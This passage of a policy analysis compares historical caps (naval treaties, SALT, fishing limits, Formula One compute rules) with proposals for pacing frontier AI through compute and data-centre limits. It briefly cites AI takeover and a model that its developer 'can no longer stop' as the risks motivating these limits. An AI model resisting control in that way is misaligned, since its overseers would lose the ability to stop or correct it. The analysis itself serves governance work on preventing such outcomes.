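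Export controls could also make a later cap harder to enforce, by encouraging China to build a chip industry that foreign inspectors know little about. Anthropic sees little sign of this so far. It cites an analysis that puts Huawei's total output of AI computing power at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. If those figures are right, China will depend on foreign chips for some years, and inspectors could still enforce a cap negotiated during that time by watching a small number of suppliers.

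## What caps did to competition in warships, missiles, fishing and motor racing

No cap on compute has yet applied to every AI developer, but competitors in other fields have accepted limits on something they all needed. Navies capped the tonnage of their battleships, and the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of missile launchers. Fishing authorities restricted boats and days at sea, and Formula One rationed wind tunnel time and computing. In all four cases, competitors put more effort into whatever the limits didn't cover, but how much this mattered varied widely.

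### Battleships and cruisers

After the First World War, the United States planned a fleet of 50 modern battleships, and Japan and Britain were preparing large building programs. In February 1922 five powers signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which capped each navy's total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). Britain and the United States could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The parties measured tonnage by standard displacement, the weight of a ship ready for sea but without fuel or reserve water for its boilers.

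The treaty required the United States to give up 30 capital ships, counting those still on order. Britain had to give up 23 and Japan 17. The US Navy sank one unfinished battleship, the *Washington*, as a target in 1924. Britain began building two permitted ships at the end of 1922, and none of the three largest navies started another battleship until 1937.

Navies shifted their effort to cruisers. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, had proposed limiting smaller warships in the same proportions as battleships. But Britain wanted 450,000 tons of cruisers for itself and only 300,000 for the United States, and the delegates gave up on limiting total tonnage. They agreed only that no cruiser could exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns larger than 8 inches, partly because Britain wanted to keep some large cruisers it was already building. Soon no major navy wanted cruisers smaller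 than the limit, and the powers competed to build ships of that size.

A 1927 conference in Geneva failed to agree on limits for cruisers. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 capped the total tonnage of cruisers with 8-inch guns at 180,000 tons for the United States, 146,800 for Britain and 108,400 for Japan. It also set separate totals for cruisers with smaller guns, destroyers and submarines. Japan and the United States responded by building large cruisers with fifteen guns of about 6 inches, which counted toward the total for cruisers with smaller guns. After the treaties lapsed, Japan refitted its large cruisers with 8-inch guns.

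The contest as a whole almost certainly became cheaper. The American allowance for 8-inch cruisers equaled the tonnage of about five battleships of the maximum size, far less than that of the 30 capital ships the country had given up. It is harder to say whether the contest became less dangerous. The treaty eased the rivalry between Britain and the United States, but it also let navies turn unfinished battleships and battlecruisers into aircraft carriers. Two of Japan's conversions, *Akagi* and *Kaga*, took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941.

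Some governments also broke the rules. Italy built cruisers more than 1,000 tons over the limit, and France exceeded its allowance for new battleships in 1935. The system ended because Japan no longer accepted a smaller fleet than its rivals. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would withdraw, and the limits expired at the end of 1936.

### Missile launchers and warheads

In May 1972 the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced an agreement that froze the number of American and Soviet launchers for long-range missiles for five years. A launcher was a silo on land or a tube in a submarine, and each side could count the other's by satellite, without inspectors. The United States could have 1,054 launchers on land and up to 710 at sea. The Soviet Union could have about 1,618 on land and 950 at sea.

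The agreement did not limit the number of warheads per missile. In 1970, the United States had begun deploying missiles whose warheads could each hit a different target. It put three warheads on each of 550 land-based missiles and about ten on each of 496 submarine-launched missiles, so 1,046 launchers could carry roughly 6,600 warheads. By American estimates, the country's strategic warheads rose from about 5,700 in 1972 to 9,200 in 1979, and the Soviet Union's from 2,500 to 5,000.

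The American program was older than the freeze, so the freeze did not cause this buildup. But it still allowed the kind of competition both sides most wanted, and the result was in one way more dangerous. If every missile has one warhead, an attacker must use at least one missile for each enemy silo. With ten warheads per missile and two aimed at each silo, one missile can destroy five silos, so each side has more to gain from striking first and more to lose by waiting.

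The freeze did stop the growth in Soviet land-based launchers, and on the same day the two governments signed a more durable agreement, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which lasted 30 years. It limited each country to two missile defense sites, later reduced to one, with 100 interceptors at each. Without defenses, neither side could expect to start a nuclear war and escape retaliation. The treaty also weakened the argument that a country needed more warheads to overwhelm the other side's defenses.

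Negotiators were slow to extend the launcher limits to warheads. In 1974 the two leaders agreed in outline to limit each side to 1,320 missiles with multiple warheads, but the US Senate never approved the treaty that followed in 1979. No treaty capped the warheads themselves until 1991, 19 years after the freeze.

### Fishing boats and days at sea

Many governments try to protect fish by limiting how many boats may fish and for how many days. Both are easy to count, but neither measures how many fish a boat can catch in a day. FAO, the UN food agency, includes the number, size and technical efficiency of vessels in its definition of a fleet's capacity. Owners who cannot add boats or days can still buy stronger engines, better nets and electronics that find fish.

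Deng Palomares and Daniel Pauly estimated in 2019 that such improvements raise a boat's fishing power by about 2% a year, which doubles it every 35 years. Other estimates put the increase at about 3% a year. Fisheries managers usually ignore it.

If each boat's fishing power grows by just 2% a year, a fleet that loses 20% of its boats regains its old fishing power in about eleven years. To offset the same growth without removing boats, a government that allows 200 days at sea would have to allow only 164 after ten years and 135 after twenty. Better algorithms weaken a compute cap in the same way, but algorithmic efficiency may double in months rather than decades.

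A count of boats can miss much of the growth in a fleet's engine power. *Evolution of global marine fishing fleets and the response of fished resources* (Rousseau, Watson and colleagues, 2019) reports that the number of vessels worldwide rose from 1.7 million in 1950 to 3.7 million in 2015. Their combined engine power grew almost sixfold, from 25 to 145 gigawatts, according to SeafoodSource's *More work, less fish*. In most countries, the catch for a given amount of effort fell to a fifth of its 1950 level. Many of these fleets faced few limits of any kind, so the figures are more useful for judging boat counts as a measure than for judging the effect of caps.

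Better equipment can also hide the damage for a time. Pauly says in *New technology allows fleets to double fishing capacity* (2019) that boats now fish deeper and farther out, which helps the industry make up for declining fish stocks. Fleets then spend more to compete without producing more food.

Results were better where governments managed fishing more strictly. Mongabay's *Twice as many fishing vessels now, but it's harder to catch fish* (2019) reports that the catch for a given effort rose somewhat in Europe and North America between 2000 and 2015 but fell sharply in Southeast Asia, the Indian subcontinent and Latin America. The fisheries scientist Ray Hilborn sees this as evidence that governments can reduce fishing effort. But limits on boats and days may explain only part of the improvement, because many of the better-managed fisheries also limit the catch.

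Limiting the total catch protects the fish but does not stop crews from racing to catch them. In Alaska's halibut fishery, crews competed under a shared limit until the early 1990s, and the season in the main areas shrank to a few days. From 1995 regulators gave each boat owner a fixed share of the catch. Owners no longer gained anything by catching fish before others did, and the season lengthened to about eight months.

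### Computing in Formula One

Formula One has the closest precedent for a compute cap. Teams improve the airflow around their cars by testing scale models in wind tunnels and running computer simulations known as computational fluid dynamics. The sport has limited both for more than a decade to save money and keep the teams closer in performance.

For much of that time, a team could trade wind-tunnel time for computing, or the reverse. Under the 2014 rules, it could run the wind for 30 hours per week, use computing that averaged 30 trillion FLOP/s over eight weeks, or combine the two, for example at 15 of each. The teams had previously agreed on limits of 60 hours or 40 trillion FLOP/s, according to Autosport's *Formula 1's new aero restrictions for 2014*. The *2017 F1 Sporting Regulations* (2017), from the FIA, the sport's governing body, lowered both 2014 limits from 30 to 25. Over eight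 weeks, 25 trillion FLOP/s comes to about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly an 8,000th of MIRI's proposed ceiling for one training run.

| Rules | Hours of wind per week | Computing | Tunnel runs per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2014 | 60, if no computing | 40 trillion FLOP/s, if no tunnel | No limit listed, often over 250 |
| 2014 | 30, if no computing | 30 trillion FLOP/s, if no tunnel | 80 |
| 2017 | 25, if no computing | 25 trillion FLOP/s, if no tunnel | 65 |
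| 2026, standard allowance | 10 | 6 million units per period, in addition to the tunnel | 40 |

The early rules counted a chip's theoretical peak speed, not the operations it actually performed. Rob Lewis, in High Power Media's *CFD*, explains how teams exploited the difference. If a manufacturer alters a chip so that its theoretical speed falls by 25% but its speed on airflow simulations falls by only 5%, a team can use more of these chips and do about 27% more real work within the same limit. The chipmaker AMD made such a chip, called "Fangio", around 2012, Mercedes engineer Simon Williams recalls in an AMD case study. He says it had reduced floating-point capacity and pushed the boundaries of the rules.

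Lewis argues that the cap saved no money, because teams discarded good hardware to buy chips that scored well under the rules. They also spent heavily on making their software more efficient, and kept using simpler simulations while carmakers moved to more realistic ones.

In 2018 the FIA changed the unit for new hardware to the number of processor cores multiplied by the hours they ran and their clock speed in gigahertz. It also required that any hardware be available to all teams, which ruled out another private chip. But the new unit did not count how much work a core does in each clock cycle, so teams looked for chips that did more per cycle. Mercedes switched to a newer AMD processor and gained 20%, compared with the usual one or two percent, according to Autosport's *How F1's level playing field rules have impacted computer chip choices*.

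The current FIA (2026) regulations divide the year into six periods of eight to ten weeks. The standard computing allowance of 6 million units is enough to run about 1,500 cores at 3 gigahertz for eight weeks. Teams may also simulate only 2,000 new car shapes per period, however fast their chips are. To stop teams from getting around this limit, the rules forbid testing several parts independently in one simulation. The previous season's champion gets 70% of each allowance and the lowest teams get 115%.

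Enforcement is stricter than in the other cases. Teams must declare their computers, report their use after each period and store the simulated shapes for two years. If a team exceeds a limit, the FIA cuts its next allowance by at least ten times the excess. A team that made 325 wind tunnel runs instead of 320 would get at most 270 in the next period.

Some gaps remain. The computing allowance covers only the part of a simulation that solves the equations of airflow, so teams can apparently use machine learning on their past results without using any of it. Adrian Newey, who runs the Aston Martin team, says in F1i's *Newey* that machine learning has long shaped the sport. Motor Sport Magazine's *F1's 2026 development ban* points out that the FIA cannot stop engineers from thinking or sketching during a temporary ban on testing new designs.

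The limits reduced testing. A team on the standard allowance now makes about 40 wind tunnel runs a week, down from more than 250 before 2014. But to control overall costs, the sport had to limit spending directly. In 2021 it capped each team's spending at $145 million, including spending on the computers used for simulations.

### Why some limits worked better than others

The battleship limits worked best because they covered both the number of ships and the size of each one. The early cruiser rules limited size but not number, so navies built more cruisers. SALT limited the number of launchers but not what each could deliver, and most fishing limits leave out part of what makes a boat effective. A compute cap that limits the size of each training run but not the number of runs per developer resembles the early cruiser rules.

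A cap's effect on competition also depends on how well the permitted alternative can replace what is forbidden. In the 1920s a navy could not make up for missing battleships with cruisers, but a missile with three warheads could largely replace three missiles. In AI, the evidence on whether research and data can replace compute is still inconclusive.

Regulators who can revise a limit quickly have an advantage. The FIA can close a loophole within a season or two because teams that want to race must accept its rules. The naval powers took eight years to limit cruisers, and no authority could make Japan stay in the treaty. AI developers within one country could face a regulator like the FIA, but the United States and China would be in the position of the naval powers. They would also have less warning of a breach, because a forbidden training run might take only days, whereas a battleship took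 several years to build.

None of the four caps was meant to put the prize out of reach. A navy could still dominate its region with a smaller fleet, and fast boats could still catch the most fish. Formula One crowns a champion every year, however tightly it limits the teams' computing. Like Che and Gale's auction, these cases therefore provide evidence about limits on effort, but little evidence about how competitors behave once the most valuable outcome is unavailable.

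The missile defense treaty and the halibut shares come closer to removing the incentive to race, because they reduced what anyone could gain by moving first. The halibut shares ended the rush to fish, and the missile defense treaty lasted for decades, though both sides continued to add warheads. But regulators setting a compute ceiling would have to guess how much compute it takes to win the prize developers are racing for, whereas fishery regulators know what catch they are dividing and treaty negotiators know what a missile defense is.

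## Caps on research compute, data center capacity and the pace of AI-run research

A cap on single training runs still lets developers do any number of runs, test new methods on all their chips and use AI systems for AI research. In 2026 several groups proposed wider limits to close these gaps. Most call their aim "pacing", which means delaying when AI reaches a given level of capability. A delay gives governments and researchers time to prepare, but it weakens the race only if it also makes winning less valuable.

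### Limits on the share of compute used for research

In August 2026, shortly after more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter in favor of pacing, a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project published *How to pace the US frontier*, which lists rules that the US government could impose on its own. The simplest is a temporary pause, during which companies would have to use all their compute to serve customers. The second would reserve at least 70% of a company's compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research. The remaining 5% would have to cover all work on making models more capable, including training, experiments and any AI systems working as researchers.

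Companies could keep earning money from customers under this rule, which makes it easier to accept than a shutdown. The safety share is harder to enforce, because many projects improve both safety and capability and a regulator would struggle to separate the two. The group would therefore require companies to publish the results and nearly all the code from work done with that compute. A company that used it to improve its models would pay for the work alone and share the benefit with every competitor. But companies would not want to publish their best methods, so they might do their safety research on less relevant systems. The group suggests starting with a share of about 5%, small enough to do little harm if it all went into capabilities, and raising it to 25% once the rules work. In its forecasts, the group assumes that safety research would still advance capabilities as much as another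 5% of compute would.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether companies should take compute for extra safety research from customers or from capabilities research. In Gan's model of a single laboratory, taking it from customers, mostly early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is smaller, without changing when new capabilities arrive. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research lowered the risk by at most one more percentage point. If these results are right, safety research could bring much of its benefit without a slowdown, but the race would continue as before.

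In November the AI Futures Project published a simpler plan, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), which would cap capabilities research at 15% of compute. A company would log every job on its chips, convert the hours into a common unit such as H100-equivalents, and sort the jobs by whether they help make AI more capable. It would then publish the totals, and an outside auditor would check them. On the plan's website, Larsen and Dean suggest a report every two weeks, with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that the company had not counted as capabilities research.

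The cap covers training, experiments, generating and filtering data, and the AI systems that help with any of these. It also covers safety work that improves capabilities. The cap therefore applies to the repeated small runs and AI-written training data that a limit on single runs can miss.

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that starting the cap in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI-run research rapidly speeds itself up) by a year. Any such estimate depends on how much compute companies now use for capabilities research and how much their progress depends on that compute. The plan's illustrative company uses 64% of its compute for this research and 19% to serve customers. Cutting that 64% to 15% would reduce research compute by a factor of 4.3. Under Kwa's formula, in which research speed rises with compute to the power 0.45, research would then run at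 about half its former speed, and a milestone 13 months away would move to 25 months. The delay would be longer if the AI systems doing the research also had fewer chips to run on, and shorter if progress depended less on experiments.

A cap set as a share of a company's chips also loosens as the company grows. If its total compute grows 2.6-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI reports for computing capacity, then after about 18 months 15% of its chips will provide as much compute as 64% did at the start. Larsen and Dean think the year gained is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to put a more durable agreement in place, such as MIRI's.

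At a 5% discount rate, a year's delay alone would reduce the value of the prize by only about 5%. The cap mainly raises the cost of competing, because a company that wants one more chip for research must buy six or seven and use the rest for something else. This resembles the caps that Kaplan and Wettstein studied, which competitors could exceed at a cost and which need not reduce total effort. The added cost may be even lower here, because customers would pay for much of the extra hardware.

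The AI Futures Project had raised another objection to fixed shares in August. Fixed shares slow every stage of progress in the same proportion, so most of the extra time comes in the early stages, which take longest. If four successive stages would take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months at full speed, halving the speed would add 12 months to the first stage and only 1.5 to the last. The group would prefer most of the extra time to come late, because haste is most dangerous in the last stage, and by then more capable AI could help with safety research.

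A limit on risk could concentrate the delay on dangerous work. Under the last of the August options, independent assessors would work inside the companies and estimate each one's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, which would have to stay below, for example, 1% a month. Even so, if three companies each operated at that limit for 18 months, the combined chance of catastrophe would be 42%. The group nevertheless called a well-run version ideal, because it would reward companies for choosing safer methods as well as for slowing down.

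However, the group thinks that a government could abuse risk assessments more easily than compute rules. Compute shares apply to all leading companies equally, so officials cannot use them to punish a company they dislike. A company might still bribe officials to overlook a violation, but investigators could compare the records with the rule. A biased risk estimate is much harder to prove wrong. This advantage is smaller under the November plan, which acknowledges that it lacks a crisp definition of capabilities research, so someone would have to decide the borderline cases. The advantage is greatest for a rule such as the 70% minimum for customers, which does not depend on what a research project is for.

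### Older models and waiting periods

Governments could instead restrict which models do AI research. Another August option would allow only models that finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. The effect of this delay depends on how fast models are improving. Suppose better models make research faster, so that its speed doubles every six months at first and every month later. The table compares research using an older model with research using one finished today.

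| Age of the model | Speed if research speed doubles every six months | Speed if it doubles every month |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 95% | 73% |
| 60 days | 80% | 25% |
| 90 days | 71% | 13% |
| 9 months | 35% | 0.2% |

Research speed could not keep doubling every month under the nine-month rule, so the last figure shows how strongly the rule would hold back a runaway. Unlike a fixed share, an age limit has a large effect only when AI is improving quickly. The AI Futures Project adds that people who doubt a runaway will happen might therefore accept the rule, since they would expect to lose little by it.

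The nine-month rule would also make it less valuable to have the best model. The company that has it can currently use it to build the next one before anyone outside has seen it, so a small lead can grow. Under the rule, companies would probably release models to the public before using them for research, and rivals would have months to respond. The leader would still be ahead after the nine months, but its lead would compound more slowly.

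A freeze would go further by banning any model above a fixed capability level from AI research. While it lasted, nobody could win a race by handing research to ever better AI, though human researchers could continue. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate caps on research compute as about equal to these rules or slightly better. Ideally, they would combine caps with restrictions on models, because caps slow research immediately and the restrictions help more in the long run.

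Amodei proposes a much shorter restriction in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would bar companies from using a significantly more capable new model to improve its successors for 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and may extend it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

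In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) calculate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delay is longer than the wait because each new generation of models has to wait in turn. It is still short because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In his September essay, Amodei had hoped that pacing might add a year or two.

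In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. For a 14-day wait, the estimates are two weeks and four weeks. These results are consistent with those of Gould and Bostock, but both rely on the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. If only Anthropic waited, the delay for the whole field would presumably be shorter.

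*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) uses simpler arithmetic. If Anthropic is six model generations away from a model it can no longer stop, and nothing progresses during the waits, six 14-day waits gain 84 days. Häggström calls the offer inadequate and objects that Amodei will not adopt the longer wait unless OpenAI and others are guaranteed to do the same. Häggström thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do. One reply is that a company waiting alone could lose its lead to a less careful rival. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a narrower lead also makes the leader less careful.

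None of these waiting periods reduces the prize much. At a 5% discount rate, a 126-day delay lowers the value of superintelligence by less than 2%. An agency that used its power to extend the wait to many months could reduce the prize more, for the same reasons as the nine-month rule.

### Limits on data centers

In Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, the investor Albert Wenger proposes that the United States and China agree on how many gigawatts of new data centers may be built. He argues that AI able to improve itself will need huge amounts of additional capacity, so even a crude limit would delay it significantly. He would model enforcement on nuclear inspections. Wenger expects AI companies to benefit too, because their customers are years from making full use of today's models. He argues that a company slowing down alone would lose ground, but that all of them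 could save money by slowing down together. Share prices would probably fall, but he prefers that to a larger crash later.

A limit on new data centers would leave the existing ones, which are already very powerful. At the electricity use Parshall assumes, one gigawatt can power and cool about 600,000 H100s. At the speed used to calculate the breakout times, these chips could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in 19 days. Companies could also replace old chips with ones that do more work per watt, so compute would keep growing without using more electricity.

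Even so, the limit would slow growth considerably. By Kwa's formula, a 2.6-fold yearly increase in compute speeds up research by about 54% a year, and the limit would remove much of that gain. A capacity limit also restricts running models, which caps on training do not. But it would only postpone superintelligence unless existing data centers were too small to ever produce it, which is unlikely to remain true as algorithms improve.

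China would have a particular reason to hesitate over equal limits on new construction, which would leave the United States far ahead for years. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts American AI compute at about nine times China's. Japan left the naval treaties over a much smaller gap. Wenger thinks China would gain time to reduce its dependence on exports, but that may not outweigh a lasting disadvantage in AI.

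Members of Congress have proposed halting data center construction in the United States alone. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate by Bernie Sanders, would forbid new data centers until Congress passes a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI. The House version would also forbid expanding existing ones, according to the Office of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). *Ocasio-Cortez, Sanders unveil AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Oladimeji, 2026) reports that the bill applies to AI facilities above 20 megawatts, enough power for about 12,000 H100s. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* explains that only a later law expressly ending the moratorium could lift it.

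The bill would slow American companies at home without restraining anyone abroad. PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) described it as unlikely to advance in either chamber. Local opposition may have more effect in the short run. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) reports that in the November midterms voters approved 46 of 47 measures restricting data centers. But companies turned away by one community can look for another, so local restrictions do not amount to a national limit.

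In September, Sanders also introduced a bill with Representative Greg Casar that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department set safety rules. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and that the bill has little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress. If it passed and the government enforced it, American companies could no longer profit from building superintelligence, but they would still have to worry about foreign competitors. The bill also defines superintelligence by what a system can do, so regulators would have to judge capabilities, which a compute cap is meant to avoid.

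### What accumulates under a limit

Overhang is capability that developers could gain quickly if a cap ended, because chips and methods had accumulated under it. Suppose a cap of 10^24 FLOP lasts three years, while the compute developers could afford for one run grows 2.6-fold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient each year. When the cap ends, developers can afford a run almost 18 times as large as the largest one before it, with methods 27 times as efficient. Effective compute would be about 475 times what it had been before the cap. Developers could reach that level in a single step, whereas without a cap they would have gone through several generations of models and could have studied each one.

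This case is pessimistic because companies would probably buy fewer chips if they could not use them for large training runs, and because some methods are hard to develop without such runs. But chips bought to serve customers can also train models once the law allows it.

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, focuses on the methods and calls their accumulation "software overhang". If a government delays training runs but not research, developers can apply all their unused discoveries once it approves a run. Other countries might also steal the discoveries in the meantime. Anthropic provided a small example when it postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its research continued, and Lifland's modeling suggests that the postponement will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three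 days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The Straits Times reports that the postponement also let Anthropic move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security problems.

The limits differ in which of the two inputs they slow.

| Limit | Stock of chips | Stock of methods |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on single runs, or a delay before each run | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |
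| Cap on the research share | Keeps growing | Grows more slowly |
| Only older models may do research | Keeps growing | Grows more slowly, especially when AI improves fast |
| Limit on new data centers | Grows more slowly | Keeps growing, with fewer chips for experiments |
| MIRI's limits on chip production and research | Grows more slowly | Grows more slowly |

A cap on the share of compute used for research slows the discovery of methods but leaves a large reserve of chips. A company that returned from 15% to 64% when the cap ended would immediately have 4.3 times as much compute for research. Under the nine-month rule, newer models would also accumulate, and companies could start using them all at once.

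The AI Futures Project calls such reserves "dry tinder" and worries about them most under international agreements, which could last for years and then collapse. For such agreements, it has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction", under which each side could destroy the other's chips. It worries less about domestic rules, which it does not expect to last long.

Overhang also gives competitors a reason to keep racing under a limit. If they expect the limit to end, whoever has the most chips and the best unused methods when it does can hope to win the race. Capping both research compute and data center capacity would reduce both stocks, whereas either cap alone would let competitors keep building up one of them.

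### What the companies would accept

Amodei supports slowing down but not stopping. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious. He would then try to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume research only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without falling behind.

How long the United States could wait without losing its lead depends partly on how much China learns from American companies. The AI Futures Project puts that lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted and left it nothing newer to copy, twice as long as Scher and colleagues had guessed. Parrack is more optimistic and argues that the United States may lose little or no speed by pacing, since its extra chips can run more AI researchers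 and experiments as AI improves. These arguments make a slowdown look acceptable to Americans because they could still win, but China would have no less reason to compete.

Amodei hopes for a "race to the top" among companies, in which competitors copy Anthropic's safety practices to attract the best employees and customers. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic's attempt to stay in the lead also encourages others to race toward superintelligence.

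OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November, the same day as Amodei's essay. It supports limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI and says that countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, summarizes its two principles: the limits should change over time, and developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each new capability threshold. The essay points to perplexity, the measure of pretraining loss that Pachocki had proposed, but gives no number. Altman adds, in a statement quoted by Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, that the limits can rise as confidence in safety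 and human abilities grow.

Downes calls this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. Unlike a waiting period, the principle could still directly restrict what the winner builds, if it set a binding limit on capability. But without a number, no company can tell which part of the prize it would have to give up. And if the limit rises for whoever first demonstrates sufficient safeguards, companies will still compete to pass each threshold first.
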